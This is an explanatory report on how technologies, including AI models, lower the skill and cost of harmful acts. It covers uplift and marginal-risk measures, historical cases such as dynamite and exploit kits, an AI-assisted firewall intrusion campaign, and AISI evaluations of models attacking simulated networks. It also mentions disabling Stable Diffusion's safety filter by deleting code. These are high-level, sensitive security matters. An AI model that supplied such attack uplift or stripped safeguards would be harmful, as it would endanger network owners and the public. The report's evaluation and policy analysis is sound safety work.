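# How technology makes harmful acts easier, and the case for testing AI models before release

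## What does it mean for a technology to make a harm easy?

Some technologies let an untrained person do serious damage that once took an expert, a large sum of money or an organisation. This matters in computer security, biology and weapons control. It has also become one of the main subjects of argument about artificial intelligence, because an AI model can supply knowledge, write working software and coach a beginner through a task. Part of that argument is about the facts of how much easier such tools make a given harm, and for whom. The rest is about conduct, above all whether a company should find out what its model can do before releasing it to the public.

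A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability, with no fixed threshold of size or training compute, so the set of models that qualify changes as models improve and as developers connect them to new tools. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), then run and modify without restriction. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can monitor how people use it and cut off a customer. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies and by default does not see what anyone does with them, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out.

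*Safeguards* are measures that stop a model or its users from doing harm, such as trained refusals, filters on questions and answers, and limits on who has access. Their strength varies widely. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) reports that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. A *capability evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, and in this report mostly of what it could do to cause serious harm. Developers can use the results to choose a model's safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

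### The parts of a harmful act

To shut down a hospital's computers or make a toxin, a person needs a motive, knowledge, practised skill, materials, money and often helpers. A tool replaces some of these far better than others.

Of the things a harmful act requires, knowledge is the easiest for technology to supply, because copying it takes almost no effort. Practised skill is harder, because much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to write down. How much harder depends on the field. A computer attack consists of instructions to a machine, so a programmer can store the skill in software and share it, as the makers of ready-made hacking tools did long before AI. In a laboratory, a person still has to do the work by hand, and an AI model can only advise them.

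An AI model mostly does not make materials easier to obtain. Anderljung and Hazell note that the design of a new toxin becomes dangerous only when someone can also produce and distribute it, and that many of the export controls connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention restrict chemicals and their precursors rather than information. How much money a model saves depends on what the money was for. It can save most of what would have been spent on labour. In 2023 they put the price of 750 machine-written words at $0.002, which makes writing a negligible cost of mass fraud. A model can also do the work of accomplices, which leaves fewer people who might go to the police.

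Motive is the one part that a tool does not ordinarily supply.

A tool's effect depends on which part of the harmful act a person is missing, since the act needs all its parts. A recipe doesn't help someone who can't get the ingredients. Kapoor and colleagues raise this point about biological weapons, where access to information may never have been the main barrier. But a tool that supplies only one part can make a large difference to someone who lacks only that part.

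### Uplift and marginal risk

*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with a given tool than with the best alternative already available to them. Suppose 10 in 100 beginners could complete a task with textbooks and a search engine, and 15 in 100 could if they also had an AI model. The uplift is five percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. The ten who would have succeeded anyway don't count towards it, however much the model helped them. To measure uplift properly, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare the results.

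Any claim of "uplift" has to state what is being compared, because organisations use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts two uses. RAND, a research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) has in mind harmful tasks by bad actors. When OpenAI used the term in 2024, it meant the change in a model's performance from one version to the next, with no human in the comparison.

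Two careful studies of the same task can disagree if they use different baselines. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compares attackers who use AI with attackers who make little or no use of it, which is the right comparison for measuring what AI as a whole has added. A company deciding whether to release a model will more naturally compare it with models people can already get. That comparison can mislead when releases are frequent. If each of ten successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by 10% relative to the previous one, no single release looks alarming, but together they raise the chance 2.6-fold.

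Kapoor and colleagues extended the comparison from one person's performance to the risk to society. They define *marginal risk* as the additional risk from releasing a model openly, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. In their six-step test, an analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, gives evidence of what open models add, assesses how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven misuse studies they examined left steps incomplete. They argue that these gaps do not make the studies wrong, but mean that none of the six can show an increased risk on its own.

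The marginal risk test gives different answers for different harms. In February 2024, "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools. That judgment applies only to the models of the time. The paper judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because fine-tuned open models let non-experts make images that used to require skill with Photoshop. It also acknowledges that the test cannot settle whether to release a model, since the test does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

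### How many people are able, and how many are willing

A simple model shows why a modest fall in the skill required might matter so much. The expected number of attackers is the population, times the share of people able to carry out the act, times the share willing to do so:

expected attackers = population × share able × share willing

The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of any real threat. In this example, the population is 8 billion, skill follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and one person in 100,000 is willing to commit the act. The "bar" is the skill the act requires, in standard deviations above the average.

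| Bar | People able | Expected attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 2,300 | 0.02 |
| 4 | about 253,000 | 2.5 |
| 3 | about 10.8 million | 108 |
| 2 | about 182 million | 1,820 |

If a tool lowers the skill an attack requires from four standard deviations above the mean to three, 43 times as many people can carry it out. The expected number of attackers rises from about 2.5 to 108, even though nobody has become more malicious. The increase is this large because a bell curve thins out quickly at its edge, and the same reduction multiplies the number by more when the required skill was rarer to begin with.

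The factor of 43 is only a rough guide, because it depends heavily on the shape of the curve. With a logistic distribution of the same spread, which looks much like a bell curve but has a fatter tail, the same step multiplies the number of people able to do harm by only about six. Nobody has measured the distribution of skill at making pathogens or breaking into networks that far into the tail. Under either curve, though, the number of able people rises, and if that number is very large, the small share who are willing can still be a lot of people.

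### Does skill come with restraint?

The multiplication also assumes that skill and motive are independent, so that people who gain an ability through technology are just as likely to be willing to do harm with it as the experts were. There is reason to doubt this. In his July 2026 essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes skill, which is what a person has learned to do, from ability, which is what a person can get done with the tools available. For most of history the two went together. Any doctor knows how to poison someone without trace, he writes, and any bridge engineer knows where to put the explosives, but murderous doctors are rare because the long process of acquiring the skill "also instills a moral and ethical code". Someone who gets the ability from a tool has skipped that process, and often belongs to no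 profession whose rules might bind them.

If Schneier is right, the model above understates the change. Suppose, in the same illustration, that one expert in a million is willing to attack, compared with one in 100,000 of the people the tool newly enables. The expected number of attackers then rises from 0.25 to about 106. That is roughly a 400-fold increase instead of a 43-fold one, and almost all of it comes from people who never went through the training.

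Schneier offers no figures for this, and readers of his blog disputed the explanation. One argued that selection would produce the same pattern without any moral education, because qualifying takes many years, teachers tend to fail students who strike them as dangerous, and people with poor impulse control look for an easier route. The arithmetic is the same under either explanation, since a tool that bypasses the training also bypasses the selection. Another reader objected that anyone who wants to kill can already find a way. This seems right for single murders, but it is a much weaker objection for acts in which one person could harm thousands, where lack of ability has plausibly been the constraint.

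Skill and motive can also be linked the other way round, because a person or group with a strong enough motive may train for years or recruit experts. Some of the most willing are therefore already able to attack, and reducing the skill needed adds fewer attackers than it would if skill and motive were independent. Willingness can also change. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) place potential attackers on a scale of net benefit, from those who would lose most by attacking to those who would gain most. When an attack takes less money or effort, the whole distribution shifts towards attacking, and some people become willing to attack even though their motives have not changed. Better surveillance or a greater risk of retaliation shifts it back. Chan and colleagues argue that the net shift is towards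 attack, though they support this by reasoning about what attacks require, not with data on attackers.

### Easy nukes and the vulnerable world

People worried about widely available means of destruction before today's AI models existed. In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" (quoted in a Manifest-Tech article on the debate he started). The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the worry most systematically in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

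He begins with the lucky fact that an atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. He then supposes that physics had turned out differently, and that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail sooner or later, because other physicists would rediscover the method. A ban on materials would mean confiscating the world's glass and batteries. Among billions of people, hundreds would want to destroy a city, and each would have the means. The number of attackers is again the product of population, ability and willingness, and each attacker could do enormous damage.

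Bostrom draws a general hypothesis from this: if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. The default condition has three features, and the conclusion does not follow if any one of them is missing. States cannot watch their populations closely enough to make breaking the law virtually impossible. No institution can reliably solve global coordination problems. Human motives are diverse enough that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

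Whether a world is vulnerable in this sense depends on both how easy a harmful act is and how much damage it does. The more damage a single act does, the less easy it has to be to make the world vulnerable. Bostrom imagines a bomb of a few kilotons that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build, and thinks that most cities would probably survive it. If the same five people could use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, one success anywhere would be enough to devastate the world.

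Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but adds that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, was unpersuaded by people who go further and say that the world is already drifting toward such vulnerability. He had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He also feared that reasoning from very unlikely extremes leads to bad policy, much as lawyers say that extreme cases make bad law, and he worried about the drawbacks of relying too much on governance. The missing data do not refute Bostrom, whose hypothesis concerns a level of technology that the world may not have reached. But Hanson's objection is fair against anyone who infers present danger from the thought experiment, because that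 inference needs evidence about particular technologies.

### The same tool in the hands of defenders

The harm from cyberattacks depends on more than the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues calculate the expected annual damage of a type of cyberattack from four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. If the number of attackers rises 43-fold while attempts per attacker and damage per success stay the same, total harm still falls if the chance of success drops by more than a factor of 43, for instance from 10 per cent to below 0.23 per cent.

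Stopping every attacker at once is more realistic in software than in most fields, because repairing a flaw closes it to everyone. A reader of Schneier's essay argued that a defence that stops one unskilled attacker stops all of them, however many there are. Attackers who rely on the same tool tend to succeed or fail together, so their number may be a poor guide to the damage they do.

The knowledge an attacker uses to find a flaw in a system can also help its owner find it. Schneier compares this with medicine, where nobody can teach doctors to treat poisoning without also teaching them how to poison. He expects an enormous benefit from models that find and fix vulnerabilities automatically. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that defenders could eventually become invulnerable, if it is possible to write code without flaws. Kapoor and colleagues add that defenders have better access to their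 own systems than attackers do, and so have more to gain from fast automated analysis.

But attackers have a long-standing advantage, because they need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Kapoor and colleagues note that the optimistic case also depends on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and spending the money to use them, and on more capable models not shifting the balance towards attack. A hospital running ten-year-old software may meet none of these conditions. Outside computing, the defender's repair is often slower, because something like a vaccine has to be physically delivered. Much therefore depends on who gets the tool first and how long the others have to wait for it.

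## Which earlier technologies put harm within reach of more people, and did more harm follow?

Hanson asked for a data series showing that destruction was becoming easier, and his list included guns, bombs and hacking. All three have histories long enough to check. In each case, a tool spread from a few trained users to many untrained ones, and people have counted at least some of the harm. The counts are hard to interpret because politics, policing and motives changed at the same time as the tools.

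### Cronin's theory of open technologies

In *Power to the People* (2020), Audrey Kurth Cronin, a security scholar at American University, examines why violent groups take up some technologies and ignore others. She starts by distinguishing closed from open innovation. In *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020), an article drawn from the book, she describes closed technologies such as battleships, radar and nuclear weapons as expensive, rare and difficult to build. Governments usually pay for them over many years and restrict access through secrecy and security clearances. Ordinary people can buy, use and adapt open technologies, often for purposes their inventors never had in mind. She thinks the present has more in common with the late nineteenth century, when the public could buy explosives at a hardware store or by post, than with the Cold War.

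The technologies that violent groups adopt share several features, according to the book review *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020). They are accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry, easy to conceal and effective. They also work in many settings, become more powerful when other new technologies arrive at the same time, have symbolic significance, and can be used in unexpected ways. A review from Air University Press adds that they are no longer cutting-edge.

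Almost all of these features also make a technology useful to everyone else, which limits what the list can predict. The political scientist Deborah Avant raised this objection in a published exchange about the book (Law, Avant and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XII-14*). A mobile phone meets most of the criteria. Cronin chose her two main cases, dynamite and the Kalashnikov, because their effect on political violence was so large. She also examines explosives that were not widely adopted, which helps explain why dynamite beat its rivals, but we cannot tell from two successes how often a technology with all these features spreads and does little harm. A reviewer for the American Physical Society (APS) found that she had not made a strong case that terrorists could carry out the attacks she describes with the newer technologies in the book.

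### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. Cronin calls it the first high explosive that was stable and safe to detonate. It sold for 36 cents a pound in Oregon. Nobel tried to control it through patents and his own factories, but competitors brought out as many as 125 varieties. Governments hesitated to regulate a product that mines and railways depended on.

Dynamite was too unstable for long-range artillery, so armies had little use for it, but it suited small groups who wanted a weapon one person could carry. Hammes counts the 1881 killing of Tsar Alexander II by the Russian group Narodnaya Volya ("People's Will") among the early attacks. Jensen records in *Anarchist Terrorism and Global Diasporas, 1878–1914* that Irish nationalists known as Fenians injured 70 people on the London Underground in 1883. In 1920 a bomb on Wall Street killed at least 30 people. Cronin collected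 1,291 reported bombings and found that the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory.

That finding only loosely supports the idea that supply drove the attacks. A circle with a 150-mile radius covers more area than England and Wales combined. Manufacturers also had good reason to build near mines, railways and industrial cities, where labour disputes were most bitter. Cronin also reports that bombings rose as the price of dynamite fell, but over the same decades the anarchist movement grew and mass newspapers began to give its attacks enormous publicity.

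Anarchist attacks killed few people, considering that dynamite was on open sale. Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, calculates that they killed at least 160 people and injured about 500 outside Russia between 1880 and 1914. That is fewer than five deaths a year, including those from guns and daggers. Anarchists committed some of the period's most famous killings without dynamite. They shot King Umberto of Italy and President McKinley, and stabbed Empress Elisabeth of Austria. In 1893 an anarchist killed 20 people and seriously injured 50 more at the Liceu opera house in Barcelona, according to the magazine Overland. He used a type of bomb that dated from an 1858 attempt to kill Napoleon III. The historian James Crossland found that this design remained an important model for violent radicals after dynamite arrived.

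Dynamite partly replaced other weapons. It probably also added some harm, because it let one person attack a crowd or a building at much less risk than with a gun or a knife. According to Jensen, the anarchists of this period were the first to use letter bombs and began the random killing of civilians on a large scale.

The violence was far worse in Russia, where Jensen cites 4,000 political murders in 1906 and 1907 alone, at least half of them by anarchists if the historian Anna Geifman's estimates are correct. But anarchist terrorism began there only with the revolution of 1905, when central authority had temporarily collapsed. By then dynamite had been on the market for almost forty years.

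In most of Europe the bombings subsided after 1900, although dynamite remained available. Hammes, drawing on Cronin, credits regulation, and contrasts Europe with the United States, where the government failed to regulate and bombings continued. But Germany, Austria and Belgium passed laws against the criminal use of explosives between 1884 and 1886, and the 1890s were far more violent than the 1880s, which does not fit this explanation well. Jensen gives most of the credit to politics. In France and Italy, trade unions and legal strikes gave angry workers another outlet, and the Italian prime minister Giovanni Giolitti worked to deny attackers publicity. Police intelligence also stopped some plots. Spain relied on special laws and harsh repression, and its bombings continued. Jensen compares only a handful of countries, so he cannot rule out that controls on explosives helped. Still, the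 decline shows that terrorist use of a weapon can fall while the weapon stays cheap and available.

### The Kalashnikov

The Soviet army adopted Mikhail Kalashnikov's rifle, the AK-47, in the late 1940s. Stalin kept it secret for some years and did not let North Korea have it during the Korean War. Newspapers around the world first showed it in 1956, in the hands of a Hungarian insurgent. Nikita Khrushchev then used it to reward allies and gain influence abroad. Unlike dynamite, which had spread through commerce, the Kalashnikov spread largely because the Soviet government decided to give it away. China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were soon making their own, and Yugoslavia copied the design without permission, as Boyd Brown recounts in his contribution to the exchange by Law and colleagues.

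The rifle is light, simple and very reliable. Recruits needed much less training and maintenance skill for it than for earlier weapons of similar firepower. Hammes argues that the rifle let small insurgent units match government troops in close fighting, which was a large advantage for people who could usually choose when the fighting started.

The main evidence that the spread of the Kalashnikov mattered is that rebels began to win more often. Cronin cites figures from the Correlates of War Project, a research database on armed conflict, which show that rebels won 34.9% of the time between 1900 and 1949 and 55% of the time after 1950. She cautions that the Kalashnikov is only one of the causes. Even that may be hard to establish from these figures, because they are divided at 1950, and the rifle did not leave Soviet control until the mid-1950s and took years more to become common. The period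 after 1950 also includes the end of the European empires, when colonial powers often lost the will to keep fighting, and the Cold War, when rebels could get money, training and sanctuary from a superpower as well as rifles. A higher rate of rebel victory also doesn't mean that more people died.

Cronin states that Kalashnikovs kill a quarter of a million people every year. That looks too high, because the Global Burden of Disease study, which tracks causes of death worldwide, estimated about 251,000 deaths from all firearms in 2016, including suicides but excluding wars. The rifle still very likely made many armed groups more dangerous than they would have been with older weapons. Nobody has worked out by how much, and a good estimate would have to compare groups that had the rifle with similar groups that did not.

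### Ready-made hacking software

In May 1998 seven members of the L0pht, a Boston-area hacker group, told a US Senate committee that they could make the internet unusable within 30 minutes. They were experts who had spent years learning how networks fail. Over the next few years it became clear that people without that knowledge could also do damage by running programs that experts had written. Hackers derisively called them "script kiddies". In February 2000 a 15-year-old in Montreal known as Mafiaboy knocked the websites of Yahoo, eBay, CNN and Amazon offline, largely with other people's tools.

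The tools then became easier to use. Metasploit, which first appeared in 2003, gathered many *exploits* into one program. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of a particular software flaw. Metasploit's makers intended it for security testers, but anyone could download it. By about 2010 criminals were renting out "exploit kits", which attacked the browsers of people who visited a web page. Customers needed almost no technical knowledge to use them. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed 45,450 exploits from a single public database.

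Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish exploits. Supporters say publication pushes companies to fix their software and lets defenders test their own systems. Opponents reply that it gives working code to people who could not have written it. CPS-VO's *Publishing Exploits Early Doesn't Encourage Patching or Help Defense, Data Shows* sets out this opposing argument in its report on a large study by the companies Kenna Security and Cyentia.

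At first sight, the study supports the opponents. Flaws with public exploit code saw nearly 15 times as much exploitation as others, across six times as many organisations, according to Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*. For flaws that let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, the increase was nearly 30-fold. When exploit code came out before the software maker had a repair (a *patch*) ready, attacks began on average 98 days earlier. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reports that exploit code comes out before the patch about one-third of the time.

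The factor of 15 does not isolate the effect of publication, for two reasons. First, people write exploits for flaws that are worth exploiting, so attackers would have gone after many of the same flaws anyway. Second, the figure compares one flaw with another and does not measure whether attacks increase overall. An attacker who picks a flaw because the code is ready might otherwise have picked a different one. Attackers used only 473 of the more than 17,000 flaws catalogued in 2019, according to the security company Duo's account of the study, so they had plenty of others to choose from. If attackers mostly switch from one flaw to another, publication could greatly increase attacks on a given flaw while adding few to the total.

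Peer-reviewed work gives a more mixed picture. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, studied the publication of flaws and patches, but not of attack code. On average, flaws with a patch attracted more attacks than flaws that were secret or were public but unpatched. After controlling for time, they found that a patch for a publicly known flaw reduced attacks, while a patch for a previously unknown flaw caused a spike that gradually declined. The patch may have shown attackers where the flaw was before every owner had installed the repair. A 2015 paper by Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham in *Information Systems Research* compared flaws that became public immediately with flaws that researchers first reported privately. Immediate disclosure made attacks start earlier and spread to more targets, but did not change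 their total volume.

Together, the studies provide good evidence that publishing help for exploiting a flaw speeds up attacks on it, but much weaker evidence that it increases the total number of attacks. Faster attacks can still do more damage, because they reach machines before the owners have repaired them. None of the studies counts the people who became attackers only because the tools existed, the group that matters most to the argument that technology makes harmful acts easier.

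### Does ease raise the total, or only change the method?

Public health offers a better test. When a government makes a common means of suicide less available, researchers can then count suicides by every method. If people turned to other methods instead, the total would stay the same.

During the 1960s and early 1970s, Britain switched its household gas supply to a much less poisonous kind, for reasons unrelated to suicide. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew reported in 1988 that the total number of suicides per year in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, a drop of about 35%, while suicide was increasing in most other European countries.

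Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world in 1995, about 47 per 100,000 people, and by 2005 the rate was 24, according to *Prospective policy analysis*. Over these years the government banned successive groups of highly toxic pesticides. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* cites an estimate that the overall suicide rate has fallen by 70% since 1995, saving 93,000 lives, mostly because of pesticide regulation. For a later round of bans, *Suicide prevention through means restriction* reports a 21% fall in all suicides over 2011–2015. Suicides by other methods rose, but by much less than pesticide suicides fell.

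The bans probably don't explain all of this decline, because Sri Lanka also adopted a national prevention strategy and improved medical care in the late 1990s. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* links the bans to large reductions among young men and older women, with limited switching to other methods, but suggests that restricting the method may not be enough for young women. Results also vary between countries. In 2017 David Gunnell, Duleeka Knipe and colleagues reviewed national pesticide bans in six countries. Pesticide suicides fell in every country except Greece, and total suicides fell in three.

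So making a harmful act easier can change the total amount of harm, sometimes by a lot. The suicide data are strong evidence against the view that determined people will always find a way, but they don't carry over directly to terrorism or crime. A suicidal crisis is often short, and someone who survives it may never try again. A group that has planned an attack for months has time to look for another weapon, as the anarchists with their revolvers did. The suicide data probably apply best to people who act on impulse or out of curiosity, which describes a teenager with a downloaded attack program better than a trained insurgent.

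### Weapons that did not spread as feared

Nuclear weapons have stayed out of private hands for eight decades, although much of the physics is public. Nine states now have them. In the 1960s the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from open sources, and they produced a credible design. But they had no plutonium or enriched uranium to build it with, and the plants that make either are large and hard to hide. Bostrom's thought experiment supposes that a bomb needs neither material. Cronin also mentions the specialised expertise and government secrecy that surround closed technologies, and these have surely slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. But the Livermore exercise suggests that secrecy alone would not have been enough.

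Printed guns are the opposite case, since their files can be copied for free. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, an American group, published plans for a plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, before the US government told the group to remove them. No wave of untraceable shootings followed in the next few years, though some commentators had expected one, most likely because the pistol was a poor weapon and most Americans who wanted a gun could get a better one. The plans helped more in countries with strict gun laws, but users there still needed ammunition, which the same laws restrict. Printed guns have become a weaker counterexample over time, since designs have improved, police in several countries have seized printed guns, and rebels in Myanmar have carried them into combat. There is no reliable worldwide count.

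### What separates the cases

Cronin's features are a reasonable guide to which tools violent people will try, but a poor guide to how much harm follows. Bombings in France peaked in the 1890s, even though dynamite was just as cheap and easy to carry in 1910.

Harm is more likely to follow when a tool supplies the last thing a person lacks. Mafiaboy already had a computer and a connection, and he could reach his targets from his bedroom. He lacked only the skill, which the software supplied. A nuclear bomb design is not enough for someone who has no nuclear material. This is why the same amount of published knowledge can have a large effect in computing and almost none in nuclear weapons. The Kalashnikov falls in between. It made up for poor training and equipment, but a rebel group still needed recruits, money and somewhere to hide.

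A new technology's effect also depends on what people could already use instead. The first 3D-printed pistol added little in a country full of factory-made guns. Dynamite added more because the alternative, gunpowder, was weaker and bulkier, but assassins who already had revolvers did not need it.

Even a tool that passes both tests does harm only if people are willing to use it. That willingness can rise or fall faster than the supply of weapons, as it did in Russia after 1905 and Italy after 1900, so it is risky to treat a quiet period as proof that a widely available weapon is harmless.

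The cases also differ in how long the harm lasts. A rifle from 1960 will still fire, and no government can make people invulnerable to it. Published attack code becomes less useful as owners install the patch, so its harm depends heavily on how long they take. Cyentia found that organisations reached the same stage of patching in roughly 22 days for Google and Microsoft software, but took more than 900 days for Linux and SAP's business software.

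## How far have AI models lowered the skill needed for cyberattacks?

Packaged attack programs let people like Mafiaboy carry out attacks without learning the skills behind them, but each program did only what its author built it to do. An AI model can write a new program for the task at hand and suggest what to try next if that program fails. In principle, this could help a beginner continue past the point where a downloaded tool stops working, but in the best-documented real case so far, it did so only partly.

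### The firewall campaign of early 2026

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. These devices control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Amazon's security researchers described the campaign in the AWS post *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). They think the attacker was one person or a small group, motivated by money, with low-to-medium technical skill and no known link to state-sponsored hackers.

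The attacker relied on AI at every stage. One AI service wrote most of the tools and drew up attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates. A second helped when the attacker got stuck inside one network. AI-written programs automated the search for targets and organised the stolen data. Amazon's researchers thought the number and variety of these programs would normally indicate a well-resourced development team.

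The firewalls' owners had left the management interfaces open to the internet and protected them with weak passwords and no second check of identity, such as a code from a phone, so the attacker did not need to break the firewalls' software. In several organisations the attacker copied the full database of login credentials. The attacker also targeted backup systems, which criminals often do before they deploy ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. Amazon did not report that any ransomware attack followed.

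The attacker mostly failed against better-defended targets. The AI services gave technically accurate instructions, but the attacker could not adapt them when a network differed from the plan, or work out why an attempt had failed. In notes, the attacker recorded repeated failures against systems whose owners had installed patches or closed off unneeded access, and usually responded by looking for an easier victim. Amazon's researchers concluded that the attacker's advantage lay in "AI-augmented efficiency and scale, not in deeper technical skill".

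In the calculation Murray and colleagues use for expected damage, AI mainly raised the number of attempts this attacker could make. It had much less effect on the chance that an attempt on a well-run network would succeed. The harm can still increase greatly, because a person who breaks into hundreds of badly protected networks may do more damage than an expert who breaks into a single well-protected one.

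The conclusion fits the evidence, but it rests on the account of one company, which sells security services and recommends several of them in the post. The Record's *Russian-speaking hackers used gen AI tools to compromise 600 firewalls, Amazon says* points out that Amazon did not say which AI tools the attacker used, so outsiders cannot ask the providers what their models contributed. The researchers had unusually direct evidence because the attacker had left plans, code and victims' data on an openly accessible server. But this attacker was careless, and more careful ones may get more out of the same tools.

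The campaign is good evidence that AI helped, but nobody knows how many of the 600 devices the attacker would have reached without it. Free programs for finding badly protected machines are much older than AI models, and the attacker used some of them.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead measures how far a model can get with no human attacker helping it. It builds *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model can attack without hurting anyone. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates a human would need about 20 hours. AISI gives the model a starting point on the network and an objective, and the model has to find and carry out the steps.

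Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had given only to selected organisations, was the first model to complete the attack. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

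The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement because each version made only ten attempts. If two models each had a 45% chance of finishing an attempt, their scores would differ by at least three about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that range before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

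A range tests whether a model can keep a long attack going, choosing each step based on the last. A beginner with a downloaded tool usually can't do this. However, these two ranges left out several things that make real attacks hard. The model started inside the network, so it did not have to break in. No defenders were watching, the network lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The firewall campaign suggests that many networks are weakly defended.

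### The doubling time

AISI tracks the pace of change with a larger set of shorter tasks, each testing a particular skill. It rates each task by how long a human expert would need, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which is almost threefold growth a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

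AISI couldn't tell partly because few of its tasks were still hard for the models. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. It did so even though AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task, which lowers scores but keeps them comparable over the years. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

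The exact doubling time is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that growth is rapid. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit that runs similar tests on general software work.

The two figures are probably not this close by chance. AISI thinks models increasingly gain skill at cyberattacks as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If that's right, a company that only tries to make its model better at programming will also make it better at cyberattacks.

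### A network with no planted way in

The Last Ones can be criticized as a test because AISI built it to be broken into. AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, took five months to build and has stronger protections and no planted route in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

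On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* counts 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Their runs typically took many hours but cost little. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

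To get in, the models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. These abilities are close to those the firewall attacker lacked and could not get from the AI services of January 2026. So "scale more than depth" fairly describes that campaign, but it may already be out of date for the strongest models.

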